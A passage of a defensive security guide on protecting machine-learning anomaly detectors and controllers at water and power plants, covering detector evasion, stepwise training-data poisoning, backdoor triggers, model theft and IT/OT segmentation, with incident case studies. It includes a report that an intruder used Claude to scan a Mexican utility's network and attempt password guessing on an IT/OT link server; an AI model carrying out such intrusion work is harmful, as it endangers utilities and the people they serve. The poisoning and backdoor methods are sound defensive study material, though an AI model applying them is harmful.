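The timing of such changes also matters. Some attacks that Pasikhani and colleagues review interfere only when the controller strongly prefers one action to the others, because a wrong decision is likely to do the most harm then. For the pump controller, that might be when the tank is nearly empty and the pump must run at high speed. An attacker who interferes for only a few seconds a day also leaves much less for a detector to find.

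At the other extreme, the attacker can falsify readings very slowly. Suppose the controller holds a tank at 3 metres and the attacker makes the reported level drift above the real one by 1 millimetre a minute. The controller keeps the reported level at 3 metres, so the real level falls by 6 centimetres an hour and reaches 1 metre after about 33 hours. The reported level looks steady throughout, and no reading changes by an implausible amount.

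The only inconsistency is in the flow readings, which show more water leaving the tank than entering it. If the tank has a surface of 100 square metres and 200 cubic metres pass through it every hour, the difference is 6 cubic metres an hour, or 3%. Ordinary flow meter errors could hide that for some time. An independent low-level switch would eventually detect the falling water level. A later section covers this and other checks outside the model.

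### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers alter sensor readings as an attacker would, label them correctly and add them to the training data to teach the model to recognise them. Erba and colleagues argue that this doesn't apply to a detector trained only on normal operation, because its training has no "attack" category for the examples.

Where engineers can use adversarial training, the results are mixed. Ghosh and colleagues included two adversarially trained detectors among their 14. After CorrShift, the naive Bayes model and its ordinary version both had a recall of 0, but the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 0, compared with 0.502 for the ordinary one. The decision tree's accuracy rose from 0.002 to 0.263 with adversarial training and its recall from 0 to 0.37, but only about 5% of its alarms were correct, so it would hardly be usable.

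Pasikhani and colleagues report better results from training the attacker and the detectors against each other for 100 rounds. This raised the detectors' F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) by 9% to 14% against the aggressive strategy. The scores had started at about 0.59, so even the best detector ended no higher than 0.73. The same detectors had scored between 0.83 and 0.995 against random delays.

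*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% accuracy on real attacks for models trained on normal SWaT data plus 112,480 altered attack rows. But that figure overstates how many attacks the models detected, because 88% of the test rows are normal. The random forest missed all 53,900 attack rows and still had an accuracy of 88%. The best model did respectably, detecting 34,060 of the attack rows, or 63%, with no false alarms.

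The paper's recall of 1.0 is also easy to misread, because Mustafa and colleagues calculated it for normal rows. They made the training examples from the same attacks they later used for testing, and left the test attacks unaltered. An owner can therefore learn little from the experiment about how the models would perform against someone trying to evade them.

A simpler measure is to add random noise to the readings during training and use. Kravchik and Shabtai found that this made evasion even harder because the attacker can't predict the noise. For the example plant, noise and a smoothing filter are probably worth trying before adversarial training, since both take little effort and neither needs examples of attacks.

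### What to test and what counts as a pass

The owner should first decide how many false alarms operators can handle, then set the detector's threshold to match. Otherwise a supplier can make almost any detector look good by letting it flag more. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at fixed rates, including one false alarm per 1,000 normal rows. At the example plant, that rate would wrongly flag 86 seconds of normal operation a day.

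The test data should come from the plant itself. Blakely applied the same kinds of disturbance to a simulated chemical process and to data from a real sodium thermal-hydraulic facility. On the simulator, conventional statistical detectors had a detection rate of 1.00 for six of seven disturbances, while neural networks reached 0.89 or better for only two. On the real data, detection rates fell unevenly and the neural networks did worst. Detectors that did well on one process tended to do well on the other. A simulator can therefore help an owner choose between products, but it can't show how many attacks the chosen one will catch. The comparison should include a simple statistical detector, which takes few resources to train.

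Blakely's disturbances are a sensible starting list. They include slow sensor drift, replay of old readings, several sensors moving together, and small setpoint changes that look like an operator's work. The most useful severity level puts readings outside their usual values but within their permitted limits, where an ordinary limit alarm doesn't go off. Blakely didn't adjust the disturbances to evade a particular detector, so the owner also needs some tests that do.

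All of this can run on a second copy of the detector that receives altered data, as in the live WADI test, without sending a false reading to any PLC. For the example plant, a reasonable set of tests would be:

| What the attacker has | What to try | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors of one PLC, for each PLC in turn | Drift, replay and learned concealment | An alarm in time to prevent damage, in every test |
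| The same sensors and a copy of the detector | A search for harmful readings that score below the threshold | An alarm in time, or no harm from any readings that pass |
| Every sensor | Replay of a complete normal day | Another safeguard prevents the damage |
| Slight control over normal readings | Shifts of about 1% of each sensor's range | Operators can still handle the alarms |
| Control over message timing | Short and long delays | An alarm, or rejection of late messages |
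| The pump controller's inputs | Slow drift, and sudden changes when the tank is nearly empty | The real water level stays within safe limits |

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the process. If a pump would run dry 20 minutes after an attack begins and an operator needs five minutes to stop it, the alarm has to come within 15 minutes. Accuracy should not be a pass mark, because a detector can flag only a tenth of the attack and still raise the alarm early enough, or flag 90% of it and raise the alarm too late. The results should list each attack separately, with the delay before the alarm and the simulated effect on the process.

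The owner shouldn't expect the detector to pass the third test. If an attacker replaces every reading with readings from a normal day, a detector that receives only those readings has no evidence of the attack. The test checks whether the plant is relying on the detector alone.

Even if the detector catches all of 20 randomly chosen attacks, it could be missing up to 14% of attacks of that kind, at the 95% confidence level. That limit may not apply to real attackers, who don't choose at random. Mathematical guarantees might eventually help, but *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) found only one for detectors of this type, and it does not rest on a physical law.

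The results apply only to the model version the owner tested. Each monthly retraining produces a new version, so the tests need to be quick enough to repeat. Ghosh and colleagues have published their test program, which took 34 seconds for a decision tree on the small BATADAL dataset and about two and a half days for the SVM on SWaT. Even the slower run fits into a monthly schedule if the new version stays out of service until the tests are finished.

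## Control retraining data, updates and stored copies of the model

Plant models become less accurate as pumps wear out, filters clog, and engineers change recipes and replace equipment. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a case where two recordings from the same test plant differed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer. CISA therefore advises owners to update and validate their models regularly.

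Each update gives an attacker a chance to change what the model learns. It also leaves another file containing the model's parameters, and anyone who takes that file does not need to extract the model through queries.

### Poisoning in small steps

Suppose the example plant doses a chemical in proportion to its inflow reading, so a reading that is too high causes an overdose. The detector raises an alarm if the reading is more than 2% above the value estimated from the other signals. An attacker who controls the flow meter makes it read just under 2% too high for a month.

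If the data engineer retrains the detector on that month alone, it learns the false relationship as normal, and the attacker can add another 2%. By the twelfth month the reading is about 24% too high. If the engineer trains on the past twelve months instead, and the detector learns roughly their average, the error is only about 4.8% by then. The older, clean data slows the attacker only until it drops out of the training set.

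Kravchik and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on autoencoder detectors. Their attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector completely. The PLC and the detector receive the same false readings, and the plant excludes any data that raised an alarm from retraining. The attacker doesn't need access to the training server, because the plant routinely sends the false readings there.

The simpler of their two methods works like this:

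1. Start with normal readings and the harmful readings the attacker eventually wants to use.
2. Try readings halfway between the two. If they would raise an alarm, take a smaller step.
3. Feed the plant the readings that pass, and wait for the detector to retrain.
4. Repeat from the new position until the harmful readings raise no alarm.

This method succeeded in 25 of 28 cases, which paired seven attacks based on SWaT data with detectors using four different window lengths. It took between 1 and 39 rounds. A more complicated method, which calculates how each change to the training data would affect the detector, succeeded in 20 cases, all of which the first method also succeeded in. Each detector monitored only three or four signals, so the results may not carry over to a detector that reads 51.

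The researchers retrained the detector after every round. With monthly retraining, an attack that needs 39 rounds would take more than three years, but the easiest attacks would take only a month or two. Retraining less often therefore gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but it also leads to more false alarms from drift.

The researchers also attacked a simulated chemical plant. Unlike in tests on recorded data, the plant's controllers responded to the poison and sometimes shut the process down before the attacker was ready. All four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 rounds. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. With poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, but these came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help.

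To time these attacks, the researchers trained a program to predict shutdowns, using 518 to 19,537 simulated test cases for each attack. An intruder without a good simulator would find this much harder, which is another reason to protect the plant's own simulator.

### What made poisoning harder

Lowering the alarm threshold helped. One SWaT attack, which slowly lowers a tank's reported level, needed only one or two rounds at the default threshold of 0.2 but failed at 0.1 against every detector that read at least 10 rows at a time. Kravchik and colleagues found they could lower the threshold to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, though another plant might not be able to go that low.

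Longer windows also made the attack harder and reduced accuracy only slightly. Combining a short-window detector with a long-window one worked better still. In a test on artificial signals, poisoning the two detectors separately took 8 and 5 rounds, while poisoning both at once took 62.

Keeping the detector's design secret gives some protection. In all 70 tests, poison prepared for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's error by a similar amount. Smaller differences from what the attacker expects protect less. When the training algorithm differed, the poison still worked in 13 of 16 cases with one alternative and 9 of 16 with another. The paper's text gives these rates as 40% and 28% because it divides by 32 successes, but its results table lists 16.

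### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) used combinations of pump and valve states as triggers. The 12 on/off states in the simulated BATADAL network allow 4,096 combinations, 4,008 of which never occur in its training data.

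The attacker, who might be an insider or the vendor that trains the detector, puts one of the unused combinations into 2% to 20% of the training rows, so the detector learns to treat it as normal. Later, the attacker disturbs the process and sends the detector the same combination, and the detector then tends to miss the abnormal sensor readings. Unlike ordinary poisoning, which prepares the detector for one planned attack, a backdoor can hide attacks the attacker has not yet planned.

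Walita and colleagues tested five versions. They report results on the 14 BATADAL attacks for the four that use pump and valve states:

| Version | How the attacker inserts the trigger | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | | 0.58 |
| Standard | Adds copies of normal rows with the trigger | 0.45 |
| Improved | Changes existing rows instead of adding copies | 0.48 |
| Combined | Changes existing rows, with a trigger chosen by a separate concealment attack | 0.19 |
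| Constrained | Uses only the pumps and valves of one PLC | 0.52 |

The fifth version used sensor values as the trigger and was the weakest in a separate test.

The best version therefore reduced recall by 0.39. The paper's summary puts the 0.19 beside a fall of 0.477, but that fall comes from the separate test, where recall dropped from 0.999 to an average of 0.522 over ten training runs. The best single run in that test cut recall to 0.303. The results in the 14-attack table are also the best the researchers observed, so a typical attacker would probably leave recall above 0.19.

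The constrained version had little effect, so an attacker must control most of the reported pump and valve states, both in the training data and during the attack. An owner could also add a simple rule that raises an alert for any combination of these states missing from the plant's trusted records. Walita and colleagues did not test such a rule, but it should catch their main triggers. It would miss a trigger based on sensor values and would raise a false alarm the first time operators used a legitimate new combination.

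### Attack data mistaken for normal data

Poisoned data can also enter the training set by accident. An engineer might export historian data with the wrong dates and include an attack, or the export might include an attack that nobody noticed. In the example plant, an attack lasting about seven hours would make up 1% of a month's data.

The August 2026 paper *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested 11 detectors by adding SWaT attack rows to their training data, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the normal rows. It also tried adding random noise to normal rows, which had little effect. The table shows nine of the detectors, with F1 scores:

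| Detector | What it measures | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with memory | Reconstruction error over 30 rows | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a row is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles between a row and its neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error for one row | 0.867 | 0.302 |
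| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal rows | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Reconstruction error of a linear model | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a row from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

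The three neighbour-based methods did worst, and adding 1% cut each of their scores by more than half. This makes sense because one attack row in the training data gives similar attack rows a close neighbour. The test probably exaggerates the effect because the researchers split most of the data at random. An attack row in the training set could therefore have been recorded moments before a test row from the same attack.

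The steadiest detectors missed more attacks than the autoencoders. The isolation forest's performance did not drop when its training data was contaminated, but it missed 42% of attack rows even with clean data, compared with about 20% for the autoencoders. PCA missed 31% and trained in 1.5 seconds, so it could serve as a second detector alongside a neural network with little extra computation. However, the researchers did not design their added rows to mislead a particular detector, and they cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which deliberate poisoning did distort PCA detectors. They also set every alarm threshold using correctly labelled data, which a plant with a compromised historian might not have.

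### A procedure for safe updates

No single check catches all of these attacks. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record where the training data came from | Changes to stored data | False readings that were already false when the historian saved them |
| Keep a reference set that nobody overwrites | Slow shifts away from the original normal | Whether a shift is an attack or real wear |
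| Compare the old and new models on known attacks | Loss of detection | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the tests |
| Sign the model file | A swapped or altered file | Anything wrong before signing |
| Approve the update through the plant's change process | Unannounced or untested updates | Poison that the test results do not show |
| Keep earlier versions | Nothing by itself, but it allows recovery | Poisoning that began before the oldest version kept |

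For the first step, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide with CISA and other agencies, recommends keeping a signed record that people can add to but not alter. Whoever changes the data signs the change. For the example plant, each entry could list the dates, the signals, the person who exported them and any periods removed because of alarms or maintenance. If the owner later discovers that a flow meter gave false readings in March, they can use the record to find which versions of the detector were trained on those readings.

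The reference set should contain normal readings from a period that engineers have checked carefully, along with recorded or simulated attacks. In the inflow example, comparing readings with the previous month's would show a change of about 2%, which looks like ordinary wear, but comparing them with the original reference would show the full 24%. Someone should then check the meter against another instrument, since the data alone cannot show which explanation is right. After a genuine change, such as a new pump, the owner should add a second reference set and keep the first.

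The owner can compare the models by reusing the earlier tests with false readings. Accuracy alone would be misleading here too. In Walita and colleagues' ordinary tests, which contained no trigger, the combined backdoor reduced accuracy only from 0.936 to 0.919, but recall fell from 0.597 to 0.465. The owner should compare the new model with both the first approved version and the latest one, because a loss of two percentage points may look acceptable each month but add up to 24 points over a year.

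The owner can search for backdoors by adding unusual pump and valve combinations to known attacks and checking whether the alarms disappear. A program could try all 4,008 unused combinations in BATADAL, but a system with 26 on/off devices has about 67 million combinations, so the owner would have to test a sample. Walita and colleagues also suggest activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in a network's internal responses, but they did not try it on their detectors.

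To sign a model, a program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The person responsible signs the hash, and the plant's server checks the signed hash before loading the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that does this for models of any format or size. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives commands for the tool in which the user specifies whose signature to expect, so a valid signature from someone else isn't enough.

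Signing would help against some known supply-chain attacks. Meiklejohn et al. (2025), in *Position*, warn that attackers can replace a shared model with malware, and that some have already exploited weaknesses in this supply chain. But as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, the signature protects against tampering after training. A detector poisoned during training can still have a valid signature. An old version with a known weakness can too, so the server also needs a list of currently approved versions.

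CISA advises owners to test AI systems outside production first and to put the recommendations of advisory systems through the plant's existing change process. It makes sense to treat a new version of the model the same way. The approver can't judge a model by reading its parameters, so the change request should include the retraining data record, the test results for each attack and a rollback plan.

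The earlier version may no longer suit the plant well. If the owner restores a six-month-old detector to escape poisoned data, it may give more false alarms because the pumps have worn since then. Operators should know this in advance so that they don't switch the detector off. For the pump controller, conventional control is probably safer than an earlier version until engineers have tested a replacement.

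### Theft of stored models

A small detector is easy to steal. At four bytes per parameter, the network with 1,061 parameters from the earlier example takes up about 4 kilobytes, and the version with 61,241 parameters takes up about 245 kilobytes. A monitor that looks for large outgoing transfers would probably miss either one, and the thief could then rehearse attacks on an exact copy.

The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies. The example plant's data engineer could train on a server inside the plant, which would remove the need for the copy on the laptop. The NSA recommends securely erasing drives before anyone reuses or discards them.

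Models built into devices are harder to protect because a thief may be able to buy the same device. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models in phone apps and on other small devices. Someone who unpacks one copy knows the model on every device that uses it, and any defences built into it. In the paper's first experiment, the only existing defence that still worked was retraining with different settings.

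In one study, giving each device a slightly different version of the model reduced the success of attacks prepared on another device by 49% on average. A manufacturer of industrial controllers could do something similar, but every version would need safety testing. Retraining with different settings is more practical for a plant owner whose model has been stolen, and it is worth doing even if the old model still works well.

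Encryption protects the copy of a model on a lost laptop or stolen backup, provided the key isn't stored with it. It protects a model on a running server much less, since that copy is already decrypted. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area that other software on the device can't read. *MirageNet* (2026) keeps only the keys and a few sensitive calculations there, because enclaves have little space and moving data into them takes time. A detector of a few kilobytes might fit entirely inside an enclave.

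Some enclaves also leave models exposed to physical attacks. *TZ-LLM* (2025) uses TrustZone, a type of enclave in Arm processors, to protect language models on devices, but it doesn't cover physical attacks on memory because TrustZone doesn't encrypt the memory. An attacker who can open a controller in a remote pumping station may therefore still be able to read its model, so the controller's cabinet needs a secure lock.

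### Vendor contracts

The plant owner can't encrypt the vendor's servers or inspect its backups, so it has to rely on the contract. CISA advises owners to set a policy for how the vendor uses, stores and encrypts the plant's data. It also recommends contract terms that let the operator turn off AI features and require the vendor to report signs that the AI could give bad advice.

The owner should add contract terms on updates and theft for the maintenance model and the pump controller. The vendor should announce each new version in advance, provide test results and let the plant delay it. The vendor should also report any theft of the model or the plant's data within a fixed time, and delete its copies when the contract ends. The contract should specify whether the plant's data will help train models for other customers, since poisoned data from one waterworks could then affect the rest.

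The NSA suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. A vendor could honestly sign this without checking carefully, because it covers only known problems. A contract also can't prevent theft. A small waterworks may have little power to negotiate, but several could ask for the same terms together.

The plant's owner can check some of the vendor's work without seeing the model. After each update, the owner could send the maintenance service the same set of past pump records, including some from pumps that later failed. If the previous version flagged those pumps and the new one doesn't, the owner should ask the vendor why before relying on the new version's list.

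## Separate IT from OT and choose where the model runs

Someone who takes over an office computer shouldn't be able to use it to reach a pump controller. For decades, plants have relied on network segmentation to prevent this. How well segmentation protects an AI model depends on where the model runs and which way data can cross each boundary.

### How segmentation differs in IT and OT

In an office network, segmentation mainly contains break-ins and controls who can see which data. Administrators usually group computers by department or application and set the boundaries in software. In a plant, according to CISA, segmentation mainly protects the physical process and keeps it running. The boundaries follow the process, enclosing a treatment stage or a safety system, for example, and often consist of separate cables and switches. Data should mostly flow out of the plant, with as few connections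 into it as possible.

Plants also tolerate much less disruption than offices. When an IT team isolates an infected office segment for an afternoon, the worst result is usually lost work, but cutting a PLC off from its level sensor may cause a tank to overflow. CISA therefore advises owners to design each segment to keep its critical functions running without outside networks. Any AI model that the process needs from second to second should run on the process's side of the boundary. NCSC suggests asking whether an outage in a business system could shut down an industrial one.

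### Zones, conduits and the DMZ

ISA/IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control security, describes a segmented plant as a set of zones and conduits. A zone is a group of systems with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between two zones. The owner assigns every system to a zone, then lists the data that has to cross between zones. Each conduit gets a short list of permitted traffic that specifies the devices, direction and purpose, and firewalls block everything else.

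Zones don't have to match the Purdue levels. In the example plant, a PLC runs a pump, and a safety switch stops the pump when the tank is nearly empty. Both devices are close to the equipment, but they belong in different zones because an intruder who can reprogram the PLC should not also be able to disable the switch.

The demilitarized zone (DMZ) is a buffer network between IT and OT. No connection should run straight through it. For process data, NCSC recommends copying data one way from the plant's historian to a second historian in the DMZ. Office systems then query the copy and never connect to the original.

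The simplest firewall rules check addresses and port numbers, which NCSC considers the minimum between zones. A firewall with deep packet inspection also reads the industrial command inside each message, so it can allow a system to read a PLC's values but not change them. That suits an anomaly detector, which never needs to write to a PLC. But the firewall has to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, so an intruder who takes over the firewall can read everything that passes through.

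A jump host is a hardened computer in the DMZ that every remote user must pass through. CISA strongly recommends making one the only entry point for remote access, with the identity checks covered in the next section. The jump host replaces the separate connections that vendors tend to set up for themselves. In the example plant, the pump controller's installer would log in to the jump host and from there could reach only the pump controller's server.

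NCSC also advises that systems inside the plant initiate all connections, so that no port on the boundary accepts connections from outside. This is sensible, but traffic still flows both ways because replies return over the same connection, and a compromised server at the other end can send back something harmful.

### Data diodes

A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data through in one direction only. In a common design, one side has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so the device cannot send a signal back. An intruder with administrator rights or an engineer making a mistake can change a firewall's rules, but neither can reverse a diode through software.

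The sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. The receiver has to detect gaps itself, for example by checking message numbers, and the sender can repeat each message in case one gets lost. The example plant has plenty of room for repetition because its 51 signals produce only about 18 megabytes a day at four bytes per reading, not counting timestamps and message headers.

NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, so it won't stop a false tank level reading. NCSC also warns against installing two diodes in opposite directions and letting software on the trusted side manage two-way communication. That software then has to process untrusted data, which brings back much of the risk the diodes were meant to remove.

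NCSC suggests the hardware for high-threat or high-risk sites. Other plants can use a one-way protocol and firewall rules, which cost less but protect the plant only while the rules stay correct.

### Four places to run a model

An owner can run a model inside the control zone, in the DMZ, or outside the plant, either with data flowing only outwards or with commands coming back:

| Placement | Paths it closes | Paths it leaves | Delay and upkeep |
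|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the control zone | Queries, false readings and altered training data from IT or the internet | An intruder in OT can record the model's traffic, falsify its inputs or poison its training data | Almost no delay; engineers must bring every update in |
| In the DMZ, fed one way | Direct access from IT to live readings; any effect of the model on the process | An intruder who takes over the DMZ server can query, copy or mislead the model; false readings from OT still arrive | Seconds to minutes; one more server to patch |
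| Outside, with data pushed one way | Any route from the model or its vendor into the plant | Extraction through customer accounts; theft or poisoning at the vendor; tampering with data after it leaves | Minutes to a day; little upkeep, but dependence on the vendor |
| Outside, with commands returned | Very few | All the paths in the row above, and a misled model can also move equipment | Every decision depends on an outside link; the plant needs a fallback |

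The control zone is the best place for a model that acts every second, but any code hidden in a malicious update would then run next to the PLCs, so the checks on signatures and approved versions matter most in this zone.

A model in the DMZ is easier to maintain, because staff can restart its server without stopping a pump. But intruders also look there first. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that disruption in 2025 often came through boundary systems, including servers that ran historian and engineering functions. A detector that reads a copy of the historian would also receive any false readings saved in the original.

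Delay can rule out some locations for the model. In the earlier example, a pump runs dry 20 minutes after an attack begins, and operators need the alarm within 15. If a detector outside the plant receives readings in five-minute batches, the first readings from an attack that starts just after one batch won't arrive for almost five minutes. That leaves about ten minutes to score the data and warn the operators. With hourly batches, the pump could run dry 40 minutes before the readings leave the plant. The alarm also can't return over a one-way link, so it would have to reach the operators by telephone or on a separate screen.

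Running a controller outside the OT network and sending its commands back in is the hardest arrangement to defend. CISA and its partners warn that cloud-based supervision can add delay. NCSC advises that analytics, monitoring and business systems should observe the plant but have no direct control over it. If a vendor offers only a cloud product, the owner could reduce the risk by accepting only one number within a fixed range on the return path, and by having the PLC return to conventional control when the numbers stop arriving. I would still treat a cloud-only product as a reason to look for another vendor.

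### Why the guidance prefers pushed data

The maintenance vendor could get its data in three ways. In a pull arrangement, the vendor's service logs in to the plant's historian whenever it needs new readings. The vendor then holds a password and a permanent route into the plant, and anyone who breaks into the vendor gets both. In a push arrangement, the plant sends a file every night and the vendor has no route into the plant. In a brokered arrangement, both sides connect to a server in the DMZ and never to each other.

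CISA and its partners prefer pushed or brokered data so that the AI system does not become a lasting attack path into OT. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, where a person or program checks outgoing files before they leave. They also suggest sending only the features or summaries the model needs.

Sending summaries greatly reduces the amount of data exposed. If the maintenance model needs a daily row of ten numbers for each of the example plant's 12 pumps, the plant sends 120 numbers a day instead of 4.4 million. A thief could learn something about the pumps from those rows but could not use them to train a substitute for the anomaly detector. The buffer check also becomes easy, because a file with thousands of values is obviously wrong.

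A one-way link does not protect data that has already crossed it. The vendor's staff, its other customers and anyone who breaks in can still attack the maintenance model. CISA and its partners also warn that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers design a more targeted attack on the process. A complete copy of the historian in the DMZ is such a collection. The learned concealment attack on WADI needed only 16 hours of recordings, so an intruder on the office network who could read the copied historian for a day might get enough data for a similar attack.

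The diode would still make that attack harder, because the intruder could not send false readings back through it and would need a second route into the control network. The owner should therefore limit which signals reach the DMZ and how many months of them stay there, even if the diode works perfectly.

### The permitted flows in the example plant

For the example plant, the pump controller belongs in the control zone, because it acts every second. The anomaly detector belongs in a separate monitoring zone inside OT, where its alarms can reach operators quickly. The maintenance model can stay with the vendor, since a day's delay does no harm. The permitted flows would be:

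| From | To | What may pass | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCs | Pump controller | Tank levels and flows | Within the control zone |
| Pump controller | PLCs | Pump settings | Within the control zone |
| PLC network | Anomaly detector | Copies of all 51 signals | A tap that can only listen |
| Anomaly detector | Operators' screens | Alarms and broad score bands | Firewall that allows only these messages |
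| Plant historian | DMZ historian | Signals that office staff need | Data diode |
| DMZ historian | Maintenance vendor | 12 rows of pump data a day | The plant opens the connection and sends |
| Maintenance vendor | Planners in the office | List of pumps to inspect | Office network, with no route to the DMZ or OT |
| Installer | Pump controller's server | Updates and repairs | Jump host, enabled only for agreed visits |

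The tap copies traffic close to the PLCs, so an intruder on the SCADA server or the historian can't change what the detector receives, although one who has taken over a PLC still can. The data engineer retrains the detector on a server in the monitoring zone, so neither the training data nor the model file has to leave OT.

The installer's connection is the only permitted route into OT from outside, and the diode does not protect it. If the installer needs the connection only twice a year, the owner could reasonably remove it and pay for two site visits instead.

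This layout also helps in an emergency. NCSC advises every owner to have a tested plan for isolating OT, and notes that a site with hardware-enforced links may be able to keep them running while it disconnects everything else. The example plant could switch off the jump host and keep both the pump controller and the detector working. The vendor would still get its data if the DMZ was safe to use. The owner should test this during a quiet period, when a forgotten dependency is much easier to fix.

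### How attackers reached a Polish heat and power plant

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, attributes all the attacks to the same group. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity.

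A second, smaller heat and power plant was less fortunate. It supplies about 50,000 residents, and the attackers stopped its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. CERT Polska (2026) announced in August that the investigation had taken more than three months and had uncovered a route into OT that nobody had previously observed. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces this route from a wind farm, through a grid operator's private mobile network, to the plant's controllers:

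| Boundary | What it was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm's firewall and remote-access gateway | Keeping outsiders out and dividing the farm's network | The attacker gained administrator rights on the one device that did both jobs |
| Serial link to the grid operator | Limiting what could pass between the operator and the farm's control unit | The attacker went through the cellular router's administration interface instead |
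| Private mobile network | Connecting the operator's remote equipment away from the internet | Any device on it could connect to any other |
| Controller with a cellular modem at the heat plant | Exchanging data with the grid operator | It accepted the default administrator password |
| Heat plant's main firewall | Guarding the expected entrance | The attacker failed to log in to it, but was already behind it |

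The wind farms had separate virtual networks, but these offered little protection once the attacker controlled the firewall that enforced them. CERT Polska could not determine exactly how the attacker gained that control, because the attacker wiped the devices. Remote login required no second factor, some of the devices had a history of serious vulnerabilities, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites.

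The heat plant's decisive failure was probably trusting the private mobile network. The controller with the modem could reach both the SCADA systems and the PLCs, so anyone who logged in to it with the default password could reach them too. CERT Polska now recommends treating such a network as untrusted, blocking connections between the devices on it, and permitting only the traffic that the plant needs. A plant should trust a network run by someone else no more than the internet if it can't verify how that network is run.

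The attacker explored the plant's network for about a week. On the morning of the attack, they switched several PLCs to stop mode and locked them with a password. Maintenance was under way, and staff initially blamed a contractor's mistake. Staff began recovery at about 7:30, while the attacker was still connected, and restored the PLCs from backups quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

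Neither report mentions an attack on an AI model. But an attacker who spent a week in the example plant's control network could record 604,800 rows of the pump controller's inputs and outputs, about twice the highest estimate of the number needed to copy the detector. Recordings of a quiet week would still have the gaps described earlier.

The jump hosts at the larger heat and power plant failed to stop the attacker. The attacker logged in to the plant's remote-access gateway, where saved shortcuts contained the jump hosts' usernames and passwords, so one click opened a session with no further check. Separate security software on the plant's computers limited the damage by blocking the data-wiping program the attacker later tried to run.

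### Attacks on water utilities in 2026

*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attacks in July 2026 involved more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems, many of them PLCs connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall or gateway. CISA's figure counts targeted systems, not successful break-ins or separate utilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*.

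SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* reports that a coordinated attack on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July locked out operators but did not interrupt water deliveries to residents. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) adds that one treatment plant went offline for a few hours. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure.

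CISA (2026) warned that vendors, integrators or operators had installed some of the modems without documenting them, and that routine scans may miss them. Even utilities with mature security should therefore check their outside connections. The FBI and EPA point out that when a contractor uses the same network setup for many customers, an attacker who defeats it at one site may be able to defeat it at others. The owner of the example plant should ask the pump controller's installer what it has fitted at other sites.

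The FBI and EPA suggest a private mobile network as one way to isolate such modems. The Polish attacker used this type of network, but the advice is still reasonable for a PLC that is open to the internet. The owner also needs a firewall between the modem and the PLC, and needs the mobile operator to block connections between devices.

*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a case in which the boundary between IT and OT held. In January 2026, an intruder entered the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT. Claude found a server that linked the office and industrial networks, identified it as important and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got any further.

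This is only mildly reassuring, because the server's login page required only one password. The case also suggests that owners can't assume an intruder in the office network will overlook the plant. Dragos estimates that Claude identified the link within hours, much faster than a person usually would.

### How often plants are poorly segmented

Poor separation between IT and OT is common, at least among companies that ask for help. *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* identifies it in 81% of Dragos' 2025 service reports, internet-facing systems in 53%, and elevated findings about remote access in 49%. These figures may not represent all plants, because they come from Dragos' own customers and the company sells products that address the problems it finds.

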